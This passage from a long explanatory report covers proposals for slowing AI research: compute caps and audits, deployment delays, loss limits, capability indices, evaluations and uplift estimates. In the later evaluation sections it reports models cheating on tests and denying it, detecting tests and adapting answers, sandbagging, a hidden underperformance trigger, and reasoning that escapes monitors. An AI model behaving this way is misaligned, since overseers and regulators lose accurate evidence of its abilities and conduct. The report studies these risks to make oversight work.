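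Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's total compute goes to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a rough answer. It reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

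Larsen and Dean's full-speed example is broadly similar. Its 4 per cent for research with little effect on capabilities is about 6 per cent of the example's research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. But Anthropic's figure may include safety work that also improves capabilities. The July estimate covers a single week and comes from the company itself, and the filing counts dollars instead of chip-hours. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators who work inside the company monitor such measures, and expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

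### What a 15 per cent cap might achieve

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities compute at 15 per cent of a company's total from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. This is a forecast, and it depends on when the explosion would otherwise happen and on how much research slows when it loses compute. Greenblatt's formula from the previous section allows a rough check. If capabilities compute falls from 66 per cent of the total to 15 per cent, the speed of algorithmic progress falls to

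$$\left(\frac{15}{66}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.51$$

of what it was. Work that would have taken a year then takes about two, so a delay of a year is plausible if the explosion was about a year away. A further labour uplift of 3.4× would cancel the slowdown. On the other hand, research agents and training runs would also have to share the 15 per cent, which the formula leaves out and which would make the slowdown larger.

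Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's proposed international agreement.

The cap is also a share of a total that grows quickly. You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, 15 per cent of next year's total is as much as 60 per cent of this year's. The company would get back to its original amount of capabilities compute after

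$$t = \frac{\ln(66/15)}{\ln 4} \approx 1.07$$

years, or about 13 months. Its research would still be slower than it would have been without the cap, but by then it would be using as many chips as when the cap began. An absolute limit in chip-hours, one of the options Lifland and colleagues list, would not loosen in this way.

In August, Lifland and colleagues published an earlier version of the plan that set minimums instead of a cap. Companies would have had to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. The plan's forecasts assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of compute for capabilities would.

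Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has questioned whether compute for safety should come from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models a company that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. If full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute for safety from customers, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

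If that is right, a company could get most of the safety benefit without slowing down. But the starting risk is an assumption, and the gain from cutting research is small partly because of the regulator's limit on delay. Larsen and Dean also want the extra time for politics, a benefit that this kind of model doesn't include. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. This result depends on the same distinction that makes VCAD difficult.

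### How accurate the accounts have to be

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure to misreport. The figure comes from their analysis of how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond, not from a trial audit. Leicht (2026) is more sceptical in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but says they "seem fairly easy to game".

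Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithms would then improve at 60 per cent of the uncapped pace instead of 51 per cent. That is about 16 per cent faster than the cap allows, but most of the slowdown would remain.

The same error would make a ban on individual training runs ineffective. For a company with 100,000 H100s, six percentage points of compute is 6,000 chips, enough to complete six training runs a month of the kind that MIRI's draft treaty forbids. VCAD is therefore much better suited to limiting the pace of research than to ruling out a single dangerous project.

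### Why other restrictions need the same accounts

Allocation accounts would be useful even if nobody adopted a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on the inputs to AI research needs them, including restrictions that don't mention compute, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the company is using its visible chips as it claims and isn't using others. The same applies to many safeguards. If a company has to monitor its AI agents, for instance, the auditor must check that it isn't running unmonitored agents elsewhere.

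Lifland makes an exception for extreme measures such as switching the chips off. He also accepts that a verifier might be able to check a delay to training runs without full accounts, but thinks such a delay would work badly by itself. Research would continue, and unused improvements would build up in what he calls a software overhang. Rivals could steal these improvements during the delay, and progress could jump when training resumed. A rule has to slow the research itself to avoid the overhang, and Lifland argues that a verifier needs full accounts to check whether research has slowed.

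A rule that delays a company's use of a new model for research is a good test of Lifland's argument, because it restricts models instead of compute. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, a frontier model that is ready on 1 March can't help improve the next one until 15 March. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check a similar rule. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait 10 days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait might eventually rise to 90 days.

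The hash fixes the date and lets the auditor recognise the model later without having a copy. An auditor who visits on 8 March can hash each model that the research agents are running and compare the results with the filings. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking this because doing so would create an overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

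An auditor can't use the hash to detect copies on chips they can't see. Lifland says that to verify a delay, an auditor has to account for all of the company's compute, tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, and check that no internal job runs a restricted model. The auditor also has to check that the company isn't doing the research through a model offered to customers, whether its own or a competitor's. The VCAD log would help with much of this because it records the model, account and time for every inference job. Lifland's argument therefore holds for a verifier who doesn't trust the company.

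A delay also needs more accurate accounts than a cap does. If Anthropic's research took about two thirds of its total compute, the 12 per cent of research compute that went to AI-driven work in July would be about 8 per cent of the total. An error of six percentage points could hide three quarters of that work, so the company could report full compliance while most of its research agents were running on the new model.

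A verifier that trusts the company more could manage with less evidence. Lifland calls the accounts "necessary (or at least highly desirable)", and in August he and his colleagues suggested that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Anthropic's researchers would probably notice if their agents switched to a new model a week after it was finished. Interviews and a record of which model each employee's user account used would be fair evidence that the company had kept a voluntary promise, and nobody would have to classify its research, though a rival government would have good reason not to rely on either source.

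*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as delays or slightly better, and presents combining them as ideal. Caps slow research immediately, while delays bring longer-term and structural benefits. The pattern is similar in forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, where a nine-month delay leads to faster progress than minimum compute shares for customers and safety while AI is less capable, but slower progress once it is more capable. The delay also postpones when a model could sabotage AI research. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block internal use than reallocate compute.

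### Work that is hard to classify

A cap on capabilities compute needs a definition of capabilities work that companies can't easily avoid by renaming their projects. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They want a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the cap.

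Some safety research can also make a model more useful, such as a method that makes it follow instructions more reliably. VCAD counts such work as capabilities compute, which prevents a company from presenting its product research as safety research. But the work then competes with product research for the compute allowed under the cap, and a company might drop it.

The August plan avoided the distinction by requiring companies to publish the code and results of the safety research that counted towards their minimum. A company that used this compute for capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies won't run safety experiments on their best code if doing so reveals it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities. Researchers could ask auditors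 to approve further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was still published.

A customer's conversation with a model can later become training data. The VCAD log has a field for this, but when a company serves a conversation, it may not know whether it will later train on it. If it served a conversation in March and trained on it in August, it would have to correct a disclosure it had published months earlier.

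An outside firm could also use the company's model to generate training data and sell it back, which would look like ordinary customer usage on the company's books. Lifland and colleagues suggested a simpler rule, under which companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor could check this against the datasets in the log, although companies would lose a useful source of feedback. Dean and Larsen warn that research can end up on other companies' compute or be put in the wrong category without anyone explicitly lying. They want each disclosure to state that the company is doing neither.

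An employee might use the same internal coding agent to repair a billing page in the morning and write training code in the afternoon. The log would link each session to the research jobs it launched, so an auditor could count the afternoon's work as capabilities compute. If the agent only planned an experiment or wrote code that a person ran later, there might be no link, and someone would have to read the transcript to classify the session. With thousands of agents, another AI would do most of this reading. An auditor would then need evidence that this AI classified sessions accurately, especially if the company had built it.

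Westover and Sheffield think it doesn't matter how the definition treats work that uses very little compute. This makes sense for calculating shares, but Barnett found that a quarter of past pretraining innovations took a negligible number of operations. A small team could therefore find something valuable without affecting the accounts.

The company would usually still need large runs to confirm such a method and get its full benefit, and a cap would restrict those runs. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which also supports limiting that compute. But a company could stay under its cap and keep getting more capability out of each chip-hour, without any change in the disclosures it makes every two weeks.

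## Measuring the model: loss, capability scores and evaluations

A company that gets more capability out of the same chips will have better models, so a regulator could measure the models and base its limits on the results. It could use a model's pretraining loss, its combined score on many benchmarks, or its performance on tests of AI research. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about loss and benchmark scores, and both published figures that companies normally keep secret.

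### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. To measure its loss, researchers run it on text it has not seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

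If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2. This is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that all developers use loss to set shared safety standards. A developer would not go below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers that reached the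 milestone could continue to the next loss limit.

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models quickly reach the top score on a benchmark. OpenAI has used loss for years and found that lower values reliably came with new abilities. A developer can also measure loss before the later stages of training begin. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. When OpenAI's researchers switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

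Pachocki expects further important abilities to emerge as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know which. He considers a similar leap in AI research possible from 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the faster rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate. Reaching 0.68 would take about four months at the faster rate.

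The acceleration might be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve has its shape because of how progress was measured, since recent models have been trained more heavily on code. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts it is possible.

Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges that small improvements close to the floor could correspond to large gains in ability, which makes it hard to decide how far apart the limits should be.

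### Why Anthropic objects

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He values loss as a research tool and thinks it reflects capability far better than training compute does, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. The most detailed account of them is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

The first objection is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. The table compares several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so their losses can't be compared with each other.

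| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

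Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and no customer pays for low pretraining loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Even a developer who doesn't intend to cheat could end up with a higher loss, because a limit on loss removes the commercial reason to prefer the training choice that lowers it.

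The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to pretrain smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can amplify the mistake and teach the model to pursue high scores by any means.

As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Four models are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which may partly explain its low score.

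OpenAI worries more about the risk from stronger pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve with pretraining too. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster.

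### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tested the first objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a fixed limit on loss would leave progress at about 52 per cent of its usual speed, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

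This is close to the central estimate for a cap on training compute, which would have removed a little under half of the yearly gain. The two estimates cover different models and periods, so they can't show which limit would slow progress more. But a loss limit solves one problem with a compute cap, because a developer that discovers a more efficient pretraining method can reach the loss limit with fewer chips but can't use the method to go past it.

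The average also hides large changes over time. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts total growth on Anthropic's index before Claude Opus 4.5 at a similar 15.5 points a year, so a loss limit would have had almost no effect during those months. A limit would have had more effect in 2026, because Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Companies under a limit would also move researchers and chips into reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was for Ivanov's models.

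### Could an outsider check a company's loss?

Neither Pachocki's essay nor a follow-up by OpenAI's leaders names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company would measure its models on its own private code.

An inspector with access to the models could get comparable figures by testing them all on the same new text and correcting for how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, while another splits it into 240 tokens and has a loss of 1.05 per token. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 252, compared with 270 for the first. Ivanov corrected for this difference and used text newer than any of the models' training data.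 The main result was about the same for code, web pages and other text, which suggests that Ord's worry about code matters little for those models.

Getting the right model to test is harder. Loss describes the pretrained model, but customers and researchers use a version that has been trained further. The inspector would need the company's saved copy of the pretrained model and evidence that the finished model was trained from it. Re-running part of the training could provide that evidence, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company had deliberately chosen settings that raised the loss.

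### How a capability index works

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of finished models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't compare models for long, because models of different ability can all score zero if it is too hard or 100 per cent if it is too easy. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine about 40 benchmarks into the index.

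The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Leaving aside the marks a model could get by guessing, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88 per cent on the one with difficulty 1 and 12 per cent on the one with difficulty 3. A model with a capability of 3 should score 98 and 50 per cent. The same one-unit gap in capability should therefore produce a difference of 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one.

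In practice, researchers use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Two models don't have to be tested on the same benchmarks. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard ones can be placed on the same scale if enough models in between were tested on some of each.

The capability scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. A capability score of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other models and benchmarks on the same scale.

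### What an index score leaves out

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that even the distances between scores depend on the assumptions behind the equation. Lewis compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is less of a problem for a rule that applies above 175 points, because such a rule only requires models to be ranked correctly. It is a serious problem for a rule that limits progress to 10 points a year, since 10 points may be a much bigger change at one end of the scale than at the other.

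Lewis also points out that developers and evaluators choose benchmarks partly in response to the models they have, so two measures of progress can turn upwards together because of how people built the tests. That would complicate the finding in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

A single number also averages over different skills. Two models could both score 170 even if one excels at writing training code and the other at answering medical questions. Only the first would do much to speed up AI research. Epoch AI acknowledges that one number oversimplifies capability and that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work.

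Kaplan expects an index to be harder to game than loss, because a company that wants a lower score has to make its product worse or lie about it. This argument is convincing for models that a company sells, but much less so for a model that only its own researchers use. No customer would complain if such a model were bad at law, medicine and foreign languages, so a company could build a model that is strong at AI research but has a modest index score. A regulator would need a separate score for research skills.

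According to a page of unofficial notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Secret benchmarks are hard for rivals to train on, but outsiders can't recalculate the scores, and the results aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and the different configurations might explain the gap.

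### Testing whether a model can do AI research

Evaluators can test research skills directly, typically by giving an AI agent a computer, some chips, a time limit and a problem whose answer a program can score. METR's RE-Bench uses machine-learning engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a chip, and compares agents with human experts given the same amount of time. OpenAI's PaperBench requires agents to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch.

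Tests like these measure engineering better than scientific judgement. The evaluator has already chosen the problem, decided what counts as success and made sure the problem can be solved within the time limit. Researchers at a leading company must also choose which ideas deserve scarce chips and when to abandon a failing project. The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki thinks models now help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme. A model could therefore get full marks for engineering without being tested on the ability that matters most for a self-sustaining loop.

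A broader measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that an agent completes half the time. Cornelißen reports METR's November 2026 estimate that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models were already saturating METR's set of tasks in early 2026. If METR added tasks eight times longer than agents could then manage, agents would catch up in less than 11 months at the estimated rate. Long tasks are also slow and expensive to prepare, because skilled people have to attempt them first.

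Some newer tests are still hard. SWE-CoWork, published in November 2026, places coding agents in a simulated company. The best agents passed almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks. These figures are compatible, since an agent that gets each part of a task right two times out of three would complete a task with six independent parts only 9 per cent of the time. A regulator could report the same agent as 66 per cent or 8 per cent successful, so a rule would have to specify which figure counts. The test also covers software development rather than AI research, so a poor result doesn't show that agents can't improve training methods.

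### Is the tested model the one in use?

A government that receives a rival's test results has to know which model produced them. Scher and Thiergart's third goal is to verify that evaluations are authentic. This requires that the developer submit the correct model, that the process be secure for both sides, and that the tests work.

For the first two, Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer would load the model's weights, and the verifier would load the test questions. The environment would release only the test result and a signed fingerprint of the weights, so the verifier couldn't copy the weights and the developer couldn't study the questions. Inspectors could then look for the same fingerprint in the company's data centres, as they would when checking a waiting period. MIRI's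 *Summary* of the report, updated in 2026, notes that this could catch a developer who submitted a weaker model for testing.

Nvidia already sells a basic version of this technology, but it depends on the same chip security that Scher and Thiergart doubt in the case of location checks. A model's fingerprint also changes completely if a single number in the model changes, and companies often run compressed or slightly retrained copies. An inspector who found a new fingerprint would know that the model was different, but not whether it was more capable.

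A certified test also cannot prove that no stronger model exists. Kaplan's figures include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's index. The November model, the most capable one Anthropic was using internally, scored 6.9 points above its best released model, which is more than five months of progress at the older growth rate of 15.5 points a year. An evaluator who tested only public models would have missed the model most likely to speed up Anthropic's research. A verifier still has to account for the company's chips to rule out further hidden models.

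### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model that reproduces a research result under fair conditions has the ability to do so, but when a model fails, the evaluator may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and outsiders often have less opportunity for it than the developer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on that model's release, inferred that British government testers had only shallow access, and warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

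Tests can also easily miss rare successes. Suppose a model finds a useful improvement to a training method once in every 100 attempts on average. A test of 100 attempts would have a 37 per cent chance of recording no successes. A company that made 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes, and it could discard the rest if a short experiment could identify the useful ones. Low reliability would rule out many jobs, but it would not prevent progress on research problems whose answers are quick to check.

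High scores can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. An agent that finds an answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can solve the problem, so evaluators have to read what the agent did before they treat a pass as proof of ability.

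### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may also give the answers that evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in the data or in the responses of simulated tools can reveal a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so watching models at work is not an easy way around this problem.

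A model's awareness that it is being tested does the most damage to tests of conduct, which check whether the model behaves as intended. A model that would misbehave in normal use can behave well when it detects a test. A test of research ability fails only if the model also has a reason to do badly. It might have one if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, and its low scores could then mislead its developer as well as the inspector.

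A company could also create this effect deliberately by training a model to perform poorly unless its instructions contained a secret phrase. The certified fingerprint would still match, because the company would use the same weights for its research. To find the hidden ability, evaluators would need permission to retrain a copy of the model on research tasks, or records of the instructions that the company's researchers give the model.

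### Gains that arise after testing

A test can become outdated even if it was run honestly on the right model and the model hasn't changed. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several sources of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from pretraining or the standard training that follows it.

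One way to get better results from a model is to use more computing during inference. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a method that combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. An evaluator with a budget of $100 per problem may therefore badly underestimate what a company could achieve with $10,000.

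Tools and supporting software are another source. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, and a developer can't anticipate every arrangement others will try.

Goemans and colleagues call the third source asset gain, meaning improvements from restricted assets that the testers didn't have. Their examples are mostly government secrets, such as classified data on weapons, but the idea also applies to AI companies. A leading company has its private code, years of records of failed experiments and a very large number of chips. A model that seems mediocre at AI research in an outside laboratory could be much more useful inside the company. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised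 data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although they think such gains are hard to estimate.

These sources of improvement differ in how easily a verifier could notice them. Extra inference uses chip-hours, so it should appear in accounts of how a company allocates its compute. Better tools or access to an old archive of experiments may leave no trace in those accounts. If future models keep learning while they work, the tested weights would also soon be out of date.

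Goemans and colleagues still want evaluations to continue alongside other checks. A better pretrained model usually gets better results from the same tools and amount of inference, so testing the model still gives evidence of what a company could build with it.

### Better tests and closer access

Evaluators can improve elicitation by deciding in advance which actor's use of the model they want to estimate. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since nobody can establish the model's absolute limit. For a criminal group, the test might allow a week of work and a modest budget. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant actor is the company that built the model, so the test should allow its own tools, its best methods and a realistic share of its chips. Few outside laboratories could afford this, which is one reason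 to run the test inside the company.

Repeated testing would help detect later gains. If the length of tasks that agents can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month-old result understates the current length by a factor of about three. That growth comes from new models as well as better tools, so retesting an old model would show a smaller change. A company could be required to retest whenever it finishes a new internal model, makes a major change to its research tools or gives its agents much more compute. Waiting periods such as Anthropic's 14 days would give evaluators time to retest before a new model affects the next one.

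Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could watch agents do real research as well as test them. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Kaplan wants them to have access to unreleased models. A model doing real work may still suspect that it is being tested, but if it deliberately works badly for months, the company loses much of the benefit of having it.

Regulators can use these measures most reliably to trigger restrictions. If evaluators see a model complete research projects on its own, the regulator can act on that without knowing the model's full potential. Using a low score to exempt a company from restrictions is much riskier, because the regulator would have to trust that evaluators tested the right model, that they elicited its full abilities, and that it did not deliberately underperform. MIRI thinks evaluation methods might catch up if an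 international agreement slowed AI development, but judges that in 2026 capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

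## Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research

A company may get little research out of a capable model because staff use it badly or experiments have to wait for chips. A regulator could therefore measure the pace of research itself. This is the most direct of the proposed measures, because recursive self-improvement would speed up progress whatever mix of algorithms, agents and chips was behind it. The best public evidence comes from METR, which studied the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026.

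### Share of work, uplift and acceleration

Claims about how far AI has taken over AI research usually refer to one of three quantities. The share of work is the fraction of an activity, such as writing code, that AI performs. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' output. Acceleration is how much faster a company's models are improving than they were in an earlier period.

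The share can be very high while the other two hardly change. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 lines of important code a week, and an AI agent adds 4,000 lines of charts and dashboards that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code and total output has risen fivefold, but the research is barely faster. Redwood Research gave this reason for guessing that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected more generally that the share of work doesn't reflect how AI changes what work a company does.

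Uplift is normally larger than acceleration, because researchers still need chips for their experiments and some progress comes from bigger training runs, which don't depend on how fast researchers work.

Most of the figures Anthropic has published describe particular tasks. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. In a recurring internal test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. The result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Research at Anthropic did not become 52 times faster, because speeding up training code is only one part of its researchers' work.

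### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in the years before 2025. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the uplift that the eightfold increase implies. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

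Kwa treats the value of research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\; q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and AI doesn't help with anything else, uplift is M^β. For example, if researchers spent half their time coding and M is 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

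When code output rises eightfold, the uplift estimate depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would free a lot of time for other work, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend 83 per cent of their time coding, so AI needs to have made each hour only 4.8 times as productive, and uplift is 2.91. The differences in coding time and hourly productivity nearly cancel when M, the multiple by which code output rises, is close to e², or 7.4. The estimate is robust only because eight is close to that number, and a thirtyfold rise in code would leave much more uncertainty.

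Uplift is lower if AI mostly speeds up routine code. On that assumption, Kwa estimates 2.3 to 2.7, with a central estimate of about 2.5. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers allowed to use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code by 1.8 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift estimate to about two.

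Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the rise in code per person, which was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began, and newer models are not much wordier. The possibility that people now produce a lot of barely useful code is harder to dismiss. But the estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8.

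Kwa converts uplift to acceleration using Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 therefore makes research 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress, as Greenblatt estimates, and training runs keep growing as before, models improve about 1.5 times as fast.

| Quantity at Anthropic, spring 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | over 80% |
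| Code merged per person | 8× |
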